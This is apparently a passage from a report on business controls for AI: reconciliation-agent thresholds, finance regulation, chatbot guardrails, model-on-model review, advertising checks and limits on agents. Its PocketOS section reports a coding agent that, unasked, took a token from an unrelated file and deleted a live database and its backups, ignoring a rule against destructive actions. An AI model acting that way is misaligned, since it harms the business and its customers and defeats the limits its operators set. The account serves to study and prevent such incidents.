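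A company can validate a threshold by running the agent on past transactions whose correct matches it already knows and counting the errors at each confidence level. COSO warns of "threshold creep", in which a company gradually automates too much. For example, a manager under pressure to close the books could lower the threshold a little each month. COSO therefore recommends that more than one person approve any change, and that staff record it and check a sample of postings afterward.

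Companies should sample automatic postings even when the confidence threshold has not changed. Suppose a vendor update raises the number of wrong automatic postings at the 95% threshold from 20 to 80 a month, with no change in the agent's confidence. The review queue would look the same. A random check of 300 automatic postings would not be enough to tell whether errors had increased, because it would find at least one error in about half of normal months. In a sample of 1,000, the company would expect two or three errors in a normal month and ten after the update. If it investigated whenever it found seven or more, it would detect the change in the first month about 87% of the time and have a false alarm in roughly one normal month in 70. But checking 1,000 postings would take 50 hours, half as long as reviewing the whole queue.

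### Finance-sector rules

A footnote in the April 2026 guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management. Many uses, such as drafting letters, would have fallen outside the guidance anyway, because it defines a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates.

The guidance is also not binding. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says examiners will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. Examiners may still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance replaces a 2011 version and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators also planned to seek public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative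 AI.

The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026, with a framework for its examiners. It applies mainly to generative AI and agents, and uses the federal government's new name for AI, "super intelligence". OCC (2026) bases the strength of controls on the consequences of a failure, not on how advanced the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may therefore need tighter control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By this reasoning, a bank should put the reconciliation agent in a higher risk tier if it can post entries than if it only suggests matches.

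The OCC's framework distinguishes approval of each action in advance from active monitoring by someone who can step in. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. An agent with a low average error rate could still make one ruinous payment. The law firm notes that the framework creates no enforceable requirements but shows what examiners may consider.

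PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cites a Reuters report from June that regulators had begun to raise AI in routine bank examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. A bank may therefore have to explain its AI controls to an examiner even though no rule specifies them. Examiners see many banks, so if they also collected error rates, they could compare banks that validate their tools in different ways.

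The US Treasury's Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (February 2026), which is also voluntary, adapts NIST's framework to financial companies. It contains 230 control objectives, and how many apply to a company depends on how far it has adopted AI. It is far more detailed than the bank regulators' guidance, but a long list can encourage companies to meet the objectives only on paper.

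The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, covered generative AI in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*. The report created no new duties, but FINRA's existing rules, including those on supervision, apply whatever technology a firm uses. FINRA suggests that firms keep logs of prompts and outputs, record which model version they used and when, and have people check outputs for errors and bias. COSO wants much the same records when managers rely on AI.

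In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines for all financial institutions that explicitly include generative AI and AI agents in the same process as other models. Institutions would keep an inventory and rank each use by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. The authority proposed a 12-month transition period after it issues the final version.

### Field evidence from accounting

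*Human + AI in Accounting*, by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT, is the best-known field study of generative AI in accounting. It surveyed 277 accountants and analyzed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and midsize firms that used one company's AI-based software. Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week and shifted about 8.5% of their time from data entry to work such as client communication and quality checks. Firms also finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner and kept ledgers that were 12% more detailed.

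Choi and Xie treat the faster close and the more detailed ledgers as signs of better reporting. Both are real benefits, but neither measures accuracy. A ledger that separates bonuses from meals is more useful than one with a single payroll category, provided the software puts each expense in the right category.

The firms also chose to use AI, so they may have been better run or quicker to modernize than others. The survey has a similar problem, because nearly all respondents either used the partner company's software or worked for the company, according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a blog post on the study.

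Choi and Xie recognized the selection problem. Their trial registration for *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024) describes a planned experiment in which they would assign 50 accountants to work with AI and 50 without it, by coin flip. The experiment was still in development when they last updated the registration in April 2025, and the paper's abstract mentions only a preliminary analysis of a pilot.

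The study's findings on confidence scores, which the software attached to each of its suggestions, are directly relevant to the reconciliation agent. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff* (Murray, 2025) reports that experienced accountants were more likely to step in when the score was low, while junior staff more often accepted suggestions that the software had flagged as uncertain. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* adds that accountants in general still tended to follow the AI's suggestions on uncertain transactions.

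The benefit of sending doubtful items to a person therefore depends on how many errors that person catches. In the invented example, the queue at the 95% threshold contains 210 wrong matches, and another 20 are posted automatically. The total number of wrong postings is 62 if reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the queue, and 146 if they catch 40%. A company that gives the queue to its most junior staff because the work looks routine could lose much of the benefit of the threshold.

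Gies Business (2025) reports that accountants and auditors trusted advice from algorithms that learn more than advice from fixed ones, especially in uncertain situations. That may be sensible if the learning algorithm is better, but reviewers most need to be skeptical in uncertain cases.

Most evidence linking AI to restatements (corrections to accounts a company has already published) comes from older technology used by auditors. *Is Artificial Intelligence Improving the Audit Process?* (Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues, 2022) used employees' résumés to estimate how much 36 large audit firms had invested in AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in investment was associated with a 5% lower likelihood that a client would later restate its accounts. The firms that invested more may also have improved in other ways at the same time. The data predate ChatGPT and concern tools that help auditors look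 for errors, so they provide little evidence about companies that use generative AI to prepare their accounts.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley analogy

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act offers a longer record of what happens when a law makes companies test their controls. Congress passed it in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Section 404 requires managers of public companies to assess the company's controls over financial reporting each year. Larger companies must also have an outside auditor examine those controls.

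The law let US companies whose publicly traded shares were worth less than $75 million comply later than larger ones, which created a comparison group. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used this cutoff to estimate the effect of the rules. Compliance made reported earnings more conservative, which was one of the law's aims, but it was expensive and on balance reduced the market value of small companies.

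Restatements are closer to a count of incidents. GAO's 2013 report *Internal Controls* found that companies exempt from the auditor's examination generally restated their accounts at a higher rate than companies that were not. This is consistent with outside testing preventing errors, but the exempt companies were smaller and probably had fewer accounting staff, so the examination may explain only part of the difference.

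Companies' own reports on their controls were much less reliable. In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting Under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2012) studied companies that restated their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls, and found that only a minority had disclosed the weaknesses during the misstated periods. A company's statement that its AI controls work deserves similar caution, particularly if nobody outside the company has tested them.

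The analogy between financial controls and AI controls has limits. Sarbanes-Oxley is binding, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison, while COSO's guidance and the US bank regulators' documents on AI are voluntary. Restatements are public and follow accounting rules, so researchers can count them, but most AI errors never become public. A control over a conventional ledger may also work for years with little change, whereas a vendor can alter a language model overnight.

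Sarbanes-Oxley applies directly when AI helps produce a public company's accounts. An auditor who tests an AI reconciliation agent's threshold will have to decide whether a year's evidence about it is still valid after the vendor has updated the model twice.

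## Automated checks on marketing content and customer chatbots

Customers expect chatbots to answer in seconds, so companies use automated guardrails to check most answers and have people review only the cases the guardrails stop. Companies usually have more time for a person to check advertisements, but generative AI lets marketing departments produce far more of them than their lawyers are used to reading.

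### How a controlled chatbot answers a question

Suppose a customer tells a food delivery company's chatbot that two items were missing from an order and asks for a refund. An input filter first checks the message for abuse, prompt injection and personal data the chatbot doesn't need, and lets an ordinary complaint like this one through. Saha, Rani and Shukla (2025), in *Generative AI in Financial Institution*, recommend such filtering for banks, along with software that can end a high-risk session and refer it to a supervisor.

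The system then searches the company's approved documents for the refund policy. *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the US delivery company DoorDash does this for its delivery workers. A model condenses the conversation into a short summary of the problem, and the software looks for similar past cases, each linked to a help article. A poor summary can lead the software to the wrong article, and the search can miss the right one even when the summary is good. Yelp's *The Evolution of Support* (2026) describes a support assistant that retrieves up to five articles per question and found about 94% of the relevant ones in the company's own test.

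Next, the model drafts an answer from the articles. It may still draw on its training data, which in DoorDash's case included outdated discussions of the company on sites such as Reddit.

DoorDash checks the draft in two steps. An inexpensive program first measures how closely the wording matches passages in the article. If the match is poor, a language model compares the draft with the article and the conversation, and checks that it follows company policy. DoorDash first tried a more sophisticated guardrail, but it was slow and too expensive. A likely weakness of the cheaper design is that an answer with the wrong deadline could pass the first step, because "within 14 days" and "within 41 days" are almost the same text. This kind of check also can't catch errors in the article itself, such as an outdated refund policy.

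Some chatbots can issue refunds as well as offer them. The company then has to check that the chatbot's actions match its messages, for example that a customer who is offered a $20 refund receives it.

When a draft fails a check, the system can try again or hand the customer over to a person. Each retry makes the customer wait, and Jia and colleagues suggest handing over because relatively few answers fail. The system also logs the conversations, and a human team at DoorDash later reads a random sample. Apart from complaints, this review is the main way to discover errors that every automatic check missed. Such errors can be expensive. In Moffatt v. Air Canada, a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay for its chatbot's wrong advice.

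### Missed errors and false alarms

A guardrail can let a harmful answer through or block a good one. The miss rate is one minus the catch rate *d*. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of good answers that the guardrail blocks. Making a guardrail stricter usually lowers the first and raises the second. With *e* again as the error rate, the share of blocked answers that deserved it is

*e·d* / (*e·d* + (1 − *e*)·*f*).

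Accuracy is a poor measure of a chatbot guardrail when harmful errors are rare. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers a month, of which 500 (0.5%) contain a harmful error. If its guardrail catches 95% of the harmful answers and wrongly blocks 5% of the good ones, a vendor could truthfully call it 95% accurate, but a program that let everything through would be 99.5% accurate. The guardrail would stop 475 harmful answers and block 4,975 good ones, so 91% of its alarms would be false.

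The cost of false alarms depends on how the company handles blocked answers. If an employee spends six minutes reviewing each one, the company pays for almost 500 hours a month of reviewing good answers. It could instead send the 5,450 blocked answers to a slower, more careful automatic check. If that check catches 90% of the harmful answers it receives and wrongly blocks 5% of the good ones, false alarms fall from 4,975 to about 249, while missed errors rise from 25 to about 72. The gain would be smaller if both checks made the same mistakes.

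The same guardrail's alarms are much more reliable where errors are common. If 200 of 1,000 draft advertisements contain an unsupported claim, it stops 190 of them and wrongly blocks 40 good drafts, so only 17% of its alarms are false. A company therefore needs to know how often its own content contains errors before it can interpret a vendor's figures.

*SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes a live system with the same problem. DoorDash uses it to screen messages between customers and delivery workers for abuse, so it checks what people write rather than AI output, but nearly all the messages are harmless. In the first version, a free and very sensitive filter cleared about 90% of messages. A language model then checked the rest, and Pereira's figures imply that it cleared at least 98% of them. The sensitive setting was reasonable because a false alarm led only to another automatic check.

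DoorDash also tested an image filter before letting it block anything. For two weeks the filter examined every image, while staff reviewed the images it flagged to find false alarms and a sample of the rest to find misses. DoorDash rejected the filter because it raised too many false alarms and chose a model with more detailed categories. A deployer could test a chatbot guardrail the same way.

### Results from live systems

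The most detailed results come from companies' own engineers. *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026) explains that DoorDash, in addition to its guardrail, changed the information its support chatbot receives. Staff had noticed that the chatbot misread fields or suggested nonexistent policies when it was given large amounts of raw data. The engineers added a step that condenses the data into a structured summary, and tried dozens of versions on simulated customers.

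| DoorDash system | Reported result | Comparison | Does it cover harm to people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail on answers to delivery workers (Jia and colleagues) | 90% fewer hallucinations and 99% fewer potentially severe compliance issues | An earlier rate, not given | No |
| Condensed data for the support chatbot (Warne and colleagues) | 90% fewer hallucinations in simulation, with the result carrying over to live use | The earlier version of the chatbot | No |
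| Screening of messages, images and calls (Pereira) | 50% fewer low- and medium-severity safety incidents | The period before launch | Yes, but the harm comes from people's behavior |

DoorDash measured all three results itself. A 90% reduction could mean that hallucinations fell from 10% of answers to 1%, or from 1% to 0.1%. A system that gives 5,000 answers a day would still produce 50 hallucinations a day at 1%, or five at 0.1%. Jia and colleagues also don't explain how they counted hallucinations. If they used the guardrail's own detector, the count would leave out every hallucination the detector missed, and the reduction would look larger than it was. They don't report how many good answers the guardrail blocked.

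Warne and colleagues describe their method in more detail. A language model judges each simulated conversation on one narrow question, such as whether the chatbot followed the refund policy. To test this judge, staff label a sample of conversations and calculate what share of the failures it finds and what share of the conversations it flags are real failures. They revise its instructions until both figures are high enough. The procedure is sound because answering one yes-or-no question is easier than running a whole conversation, but Warne and colleagues do not publish the judge's scores.

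sysdesign-wiki's *Turbocharging Customer Support Chatbot Development with LLM-Based Automated Evaluation* (2025) describes a similar judge at Instacart, a grocery delivery company. One model argues as the customer and another as the support agent, then a third decides. The reported accuracy was more than 90% on criteria that depend on context. For rare errors, that figure has the same weakness as the 95% in the invented example. Airbnb's *Eval-driven development* warns that using AI to evaluate AI introduces new ways to fail.

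Simulated conversations are a useful test of a chatbot only if the simulated customers behave like real ones. *Inside DoorDash's one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots* (Gong and Bamba, 2026) compares 302 simulated conversations with 175 live ones about order status. The chatbot transferred 46% of the simulated customers and 44% of the real ones to a person. Because the samples are small, the true transfer rate in simulation could be from about 7 percentage points lower to 11 points higher than in live use. Even if the transfer rates are similar, simulated customers may not provoke the same hallucinations as real ones.

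One of their sample conversations shows why a company should track other failures besides hallucinations. A simulated customer reported missing cookies and pulled pork and accepted a $55 refund. The judge found no hallucination but failed the chatbot for breaking company policy and for being wordy, repetitive and robotic.

The screening system's 50% reduction comes closest to measuring harm because it counts incidents. But there was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the fall the system caused. Pereira also gives no figure for severe incidents. DoorDash could produce stronger evidence because, according to Warne and colleagues, it releases chatbot changes through A/B tests, in which some customers get the new version and others the old one. Comparing wrong refunds, complaints and repeat contacts between the two groups would show whether fewer hallucinations also meant less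 harm.

### When one model checks another

The model that checks an answer may also receive the answering model's own account of its steps. *Beyond accuracy*, an experiment from September 2026, tested whether a fuller account improves the check, using five reviewing models and 4,551 judgments.

The researchers built 19 compliance tasks from restaurant reviews. In one, a user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. An assistant recommended either a restaurant that met all three requirements or one that was too expensive. The reviewing model received the candidates and a set of customer reviews, one of which revealed the problem, and accepted or rejected the recommendation.

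The recommendation came with either no record, a four-step summary, a detailed account of how the assistant had checked each requirement, or an even longer account. For bad recommendations, the longest account included a false claim that the assistant had verified the requirement it had broken. In half the tests, each customer review also had a label naming the restaurant it described.

Despite the false statements, the reviewing models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations with every type of record, and they identified the right requirement in 98% of those cases. But with longer records, some models rejected far more good recommendations. The table shows the false-alarm rates of the three models whose rates changed most.

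| Reviewing model | No labels, no record | No labels, longest record | Labels, no record | Labels, longest record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

The other two models, both versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, changed much less. Without labels, their false-alarm rates rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, but these increases could be due to chance.

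Without labels, the reason given in the models' output for about 60% of false alarms was that the restaurant described in a customer review could not be identified. This reason never appeared once labels were added. Many of the remaining false alarms occurred because the models treated a lack of proof as evidence of a fault, and longer records contained more statements they could flag as unproven. Qwen's confidence averaged about 94 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 95 when it correctly accepted one, so a company could not use a confidence threshold to filter out Qwen's mistakes.

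The researchers also calculated that, for 1,000 recommendations of which half were bad, the extra suspicion from adding a detailed record would prevent seven misses and cause 105 more false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. Half is a very high error rate for a business tool. If only 2% were bad, the same rates would mean about 0.3 fewer misses and 206 more false alarms, and a miss would have to be more than 700 times as harmful.

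Companies still need detailed logs for auditors and investigators, as COSO recommends, but they do not have to show the reviewing model the whole log. A short summary and clearly labeled evidence would probably work better. Companies should also test the reviewing model on work they know is correct, because Qwen would have looked nearly perfect on a test containing only planted errors.

The high catch rates may not hold for harder errors. The evidence always revealed the problem, but a model reviewing a chatbot's answers may receive an outdated article or no relevant article at all. The 19 tasks also came from one field, and no people reviewed the same recommendations for comparison.

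### How a company checks an advertisement

Nearly two in three buyers of digital video advertising use generative AI to make their ads, up from half in 2025, according to *Business Outcomes Are Just the Beginning* (2026), a release from the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a US trade association. The IAB's *AI Governance and Risk Management Playbook* (2025) proposes risk assessments, monitoring, incident response and record-keeping for both generated content and chatbots.

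Suppose a furniture retailer uses AI to make an advertisement for a sofa. A language model writes that the fabric "resists stains for ten years", an image generator produces a picture of a family on the sofa, and a synthetic voice reads the text.

The retailer first checks the facts. Software can list each claim in the text and look for support in a file of approved claims and test reports. If the laboratory tested the fabric for the equivalent of five years of use, a claim that it lasts longer fails the check. A text-only check would miss a picture that makes the sofa look larger than it is.

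Checking a claim against a source also doesn't help if the source is wrong. An advertisement Google prepared for the February 2025 Super Bowl showed its Gemini assistant writing that Gouda accounts for 50% to 60% of the world's cheese consumption. After a blogger questioned the figure, a Google executive replied that it appeared on several websites, but the company removed it from the advertisement. A guardrail that compared the text with those websites would have passed it. A person who knew about cheese, or who asked where the websites got the number, would have been more likely to catch the error.

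Staff next confirm that the image tool's license allows commercial use and that the picture does not copy a protected design or show a recognizable person without consent. Image-search software can find close matches, but it cannot show whether the retailer has permission. If the voice imitates a real actor, the retailer needs the actor's consent to this use.

A brand manager and a lawyer then review the finished advertisement as a whole. Their approval should apply only to the version they saw. If the tool later produces 500 variations for different audiences, one could change "resists stains" to "never stains", so the retailer has to repeat the factual check on each.

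Finally, the retailer decides whether to label the advertisement as AI-generated. IAB's *AI Transparency* (2026), a voluntary framework, calls for a label when AI could mislead a reasonable consumer about what is authentic. This covers realistic images generated from a prompt but not ordinary retouching. The framework's examples of images that need a label include a furniture retailer's generated pictures of its products in various rooms, so the sofa advertisement would need one. A supplement company would not need a label for real photographs of its bottles placed in AI-generated kitchens and gyms, although a gym could suggest benefits that the supplement does not have.

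The framework also asks advertisers to store hidden data in each advertisement's file, recording whether the advertisement needed a label and whether they applied one. Platforms or auditors could then check many advertisements automatically, provided the advertisers had correctly judged which ones needed labels.

In January 2026 the association noted that few jurisdictions had AI disclosure laws specific to advertising in effect, but that the EU, South Korea and several US states were moving toward more disclosure. Ordinary consumer protection law applies whether or not an advertisement has a label, so a labeled picture that exaggerates the size of a sofa is still misleading.

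People may also ignore labels if they see too many, or assume that anything without a label is real. BriefGlance's *IAB Launches AI Transparency Framework to Bridge Advertiser-Consumer Trust Gap* reports that 73% of younger consumers said clear disclosure would make them more likely to buy or would make no difference. That figure combines two different answers and reflects what people expect to do, not what they buy. It also doesn't measure whether labels keep people from being misled.

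### What surveys reveal about marketing controls

Many advertising businesses have someone in charge of AI but no advertising-specific rules. *IAB Europe finds 86% use AI for marketing* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a survey of 50 European advertising businesses, in which 78% named an owner for AI governance and 48% had advertising-specific rules. These figures are rough because the sample is small. They are evidence that controls exist, but they don't measure whether staff follow them.

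Errors seem to be common. According to BriefGlance's *Nearly Half of Marketers Face Weekly AI Errors, NP Digital Report Finds*, 47.1% of marketers in a survey by the marketing agency NP Digital said they encountered AI errors several times a week, and 36.5% had published AI-generated content with inaccuracies. Only the second figure comes close to measuring incidents, and it doesn't distinguish a wrong date from a false health claim, or a marketer who published one mistake from one who published 50.

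In the same survey, 23% of marketers said they used AI output without human review. None of these surveys tests whether controls prevent incidents. A first step would be to compare the rate of published errors between marketers who review AI output and those who don't. That comparison could still mislead, because marketers who never review AI output may not know about the errors they publish.

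## Permissions, change approval and shutdown for AI agents in operations

An AI agent can cause harm before anyone reads its output. If a chatbot wrongly promises a refund, an employee may still be able to stop the payment, but an agent with access to the payment system may already have sent the money. Controls on agents therefore focus on which actions an agent can take and how far the company can reverse them.

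### Limits on an agent's actions

Suppose a hotel chain uses an agent to merge duplicate bookings and refund guests who paid twice. The agent enters the booking system with a token, which is a password for software. Under the principle of minimum access, the token lets the agent read and edit bookings but not delete the database or open payroll files. The booking system enforces this limit even if the model ignores the instructions in its prompt. Staff still tend to grant more access than a task needs, because a missing permission stops work immediately, while an unnecessary one causes no trouble until something goes wrong.

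The chain first runs the agent on a test system with invented bookings. This protects guests only if the agent's test credentials don't also work on the live system.

The chain then caps refunds at $200 each and $2,000 a day. It needs the daily cap because 500 wrong refunds of $90 would all pass the first limit and cost $45,000. The daily cap limits the loss to $2,000 for each day the fault goes unnoticed, or $14,000 if someone checks the refunds once a week. A person must approve larger refunds and permanent deletions. The chain can avoid many of those approvals by making actions reversible. For example, the agent can mark a duplicate booking as canceled, and the chain can delete it a month later.

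COSO's advice to keep a version history of prompts and settings also applies to agents, including the settings that control which tools they may use. But restoring yesterday's settings does not bring back bookings that the agent deleted today. To recover them, the chain needs backups and a log of each action, the token used and the person who approved it. The agent's token should not allow it to change either. The chain also needs a way to stop the agent, and staff who have practiced doing so.

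### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations and payments. Jer Crane, the founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task on the company's test system when a login failed to match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, the virtual disk that holds a database, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

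To do this, the agent needed a token for Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It found one in an unrelated file, where the company had kept it for managing web domains. The agent then sent Railway a single command that deleted the live database and the backups in the same volume, which Crane says took nine seconds.

The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, according to its own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The deletion was still an incident because it disrupted the rental businesses for at least a day.

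The table lists the controls that were missing or failed. The last column gives rough estimates of what they would have cost, because neither account includes those figures.

| Control | What went wrong | Likely cost of having it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum access | A token for managing domains could delete any volume in the account | Minutes for the customer to choose a narrower token; more for Railway to build tokens limited to one kind of action |
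| Credentials out of the agent's reach | The agent could read a file containing the token | A few hours to move tokens into a secure store |
| Separate test and live systems | An agent working on the test system could use a token that worked on the live one | Some setup, and a second set of credentials to maintain |
| Approval before an irreversible step | Railway's programming interface carried out the deletion without asking anyone | A short wait on the rare occasions when someone needs to delete a volume |
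| Delayed deletion | Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its programming interface allowed none | Two extra days of storage for deleted data |
| Backups out of the agent's reach | The backups PocketOS relied on were in the deleted volume | About $30 a month in the example below, plus time to practice restoring them |
| Instructions to the agent | The agent ignored a rule against destructive actions | None, since PocketOS already had the rule |

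The backup estimate assumes a 50-gigabyte database, 30 daily copies and a storage price of two cents per gigabyte a month. An independent copy would have helped regardless of what caused the deletion, and PocketOS could have made one without Railway changing anything. A company cannot rely on a backup unless it knows the backup can be restored. Railway kept offsite copies for disasters, but more than 30 hours after the deletion it still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

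Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token had full power over the account and that nothing warned him of this. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the tokens Abdelwahab describes are mainly limited in where they work, such as in one project, while Crane wanted limits on what a token can do. A token restricted to the live project might still have been able to delete that project's database.

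Crane emphasizes the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. But a model's explanation of its own behavior is newly generated text and may not accurately describe why it acted. The recorded command and the token's permissions are better evidence. They support Crane's broader argument that instructions in a prompt are only advice and that the systems an agent uses have to enforce the limits.

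Within days, Railway changed its programming interface so that a deleted volume remains recoverable for 48 hours. Railway (2026) says an overeager agent can no longer wipe out data in one step. This is a strong control because it works whatever the agent's reason for deleting the volume. But someone has to notice the deletion within 48 hours, and a volume deleted on Friday afternoon would have become unrecoverable on Sunday afternoon. The delay also would not help if an agent overwrote the records in a volume without deleting it.

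### Amazon's response to outages

Amazon had a milder permissions failure in December 2025, when an engineer using an AI coding tool disrupted a service that shows cloud customers their costs. The Stack quotes Amazon as saying that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. Amazon called this a user error that could have happened with any tool, and said it had since introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an agent resolve a problem without intervening, and called the resulting outages "entirely foreseeable".

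The dispute grew in March 2026, after four serious incidents on Amazon's retail website in one week. One of them kept shoppers from checking out for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but that the reference was removed before a meeting about the outages. The Decoder, citing the same newspaper, reports that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted code changes.

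Amazon denies that it introduced a new approval requirement for engineers using AI. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. But CNBC obtained a note in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. According to Roytburg, Treadwell planned to add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the store.

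If Amazon's account is right, the reported approval rule would not have prevented the one incident involving AI, because there was no AI-written code for a senior engineer to review. Updating the wiki and limiting how far one engineer's mistake could spread would have helped more. If the first version of the internal document was right, senior review might have caught some of the faulty changes, but it would also have delayed all the sound ones.

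No result is publicly known, and Amazon does not appear to have published outage rates from before and after March. That month, Amazon said it had seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but it gave no data that outsiders could use to check this, according to Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*. In October, Terkowitz (2026) published a memo in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* telling engineers that long-term outcomes are a better measure of their work than how much they use AI.

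### Failed changes in software delivery

Software teams have better data on failures than most departments because they record each change and usually find out quickly if it breaks something. DORA, a Google research program on software delivery, tracks two measures of stability. RedMonk (2025) explains that the change failure rate is the share of deployments (releases of new code to users) that fail. The rework rate is the share of deployments that were unplanned and made because of a problem in the live system.

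DORA (2025) surveyed technology workers in June and July 2025 and found that 95% used AI. Teams that used it more tended to have less stable software delivery. Google Cloud (2025) suggests that AI increases the number of changes, which exposes weaknesses in later steps unless a team has strong automated testing, good version control and fast feedback. Teams with loosely connected systems gained from AI, while those with tightly connected systems and slow processes gained little or nothing.

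This is a correlation between answers in a survey of nearly 5,000 people. Teams under pressure to release quickly may both adopt AI and cause failures more often. Teams with good automated tests probably also have better engineers and more time, so the survey cannot show how many failures the tests prevented.

DORA's 2026 report on the financial return from AI includes a sample calculation in which the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, adding $344,000 in downtime costs (InfoQ, 2026). The researchers assumed the higher failure rate rather than measuring it, and they use the example to argue for automated testing, frequent integration of new code and small changes. DORA (2026) expects most organizations to temporarily have instability and lower productivity when they adopt AI.

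An increase in the number of changes can add more failures than an increase in the failure rate. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a month and 5% of them, or 50, fail. If AI doubles the number of changes and the failure rate rises to 6%, then 120 fail. Of the 70 extra failures, 50 come from the larger number of changes and 20 from the higher rate. To keep failures at 50 a month, the company would have to halve its failure rate to 2.5%. Doubling is realistic. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that much growth at the music streaming company, which responded by changing its testing, monitoring and capacity to reverse bad changes.

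Companies that sell software for managing engineering work have published more recent data, with mixed results. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* includes the company's own 2026 findings, based on two years of records from 22,000 developers. It links AI adoption to a 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request (a proposed change that colleagues review) and a 16.2% rise in pull requests merged per developer. If both figures describe the same teams, incidents per developer roughly quadrupled. Pull requests were also 51.3% larger, and the median time in review rose by 441%.

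Incidents rose despite the longer reviews, but review may still be useful. Much of the extra time may have been spent waiting for a busy reviewer, and incidents might have risen further without any review. Teams may also have become better at recording incidents during those two years.

CircleCI, which sells software that automatically builds and tests code, has more encouraging figures. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, published in its newsletter Confident Commit (2026), draws on more than 22 million automated runs from August 2026. Teams ran more checks per run than earlier in the year, yet more runs on the main version of their code succeeded, and teams fixed failed runs sooner. The extra checks may have helped, but the AI models also improved during those months. A successful run means the code passed the team's own checks, and it could still fail once customers use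 it.

No 2026 study appears to have isolated the effect of a review or testing rule on failures from AI-written code. A large company could measure this effect by randomly sending some AI-assisted changes to a second reviewer and comparing failure rates. It would need about 8,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 6% to 5%. The company in the example, with 2,000 changes a month, would need eight months, and its tools would probably change in that time. Large companies have good reason to publish their results because smaller ones would have to rely on trials run by others.

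### When approval becomes a routine click

Many companies let AI systems act without routine human review. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports on a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. For each of five kinds of AI, more than half said their teams' systems could act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval. The share ranged from 54% for standalone generative tools to 59% for chatbots and virtual agents. These figures cover more than AI agents, since the five kinds include older technology such as robotic process automation. They also reflect what respondents believe their systems can do.

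Of the same respondents, 87% wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, and 87% said AI projects needed faster authorization. Among companies that had deployed or expanded AI quickly, 46% reported security, privacy, regulatory or compliance problems, and 25% reported losing visibility into, control over or track of agents' permissions. The survey does not establish that speed caused these problems, but the 25% figure is worrying because a company cannot limit permissions it has lost track of.

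Requiring approval for every action would probably weaken control. Suppose the hotel chain's agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful. The approver sees a harmful request about once every five days. Checking each request properly would take three minutes, or ten hours a day in total, so the approver spends ten seconds on each. Approving is almost always right, so it soon becomes a habit, as it can in other kinds of human review.

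Approval requests often contain too little information to check carefully. An approver who sees only "delete volume 3d2c42fb" can't tell whether the volume holds old test files or the live database. Crane suggests that the warning name the service using the volume. It could also give the date of the last backup stored outside the volume. He also recommends that approval come through a separate channel, such as email or a text message, because a confirmation box that the agent can fill in itself doesn't involve a person.

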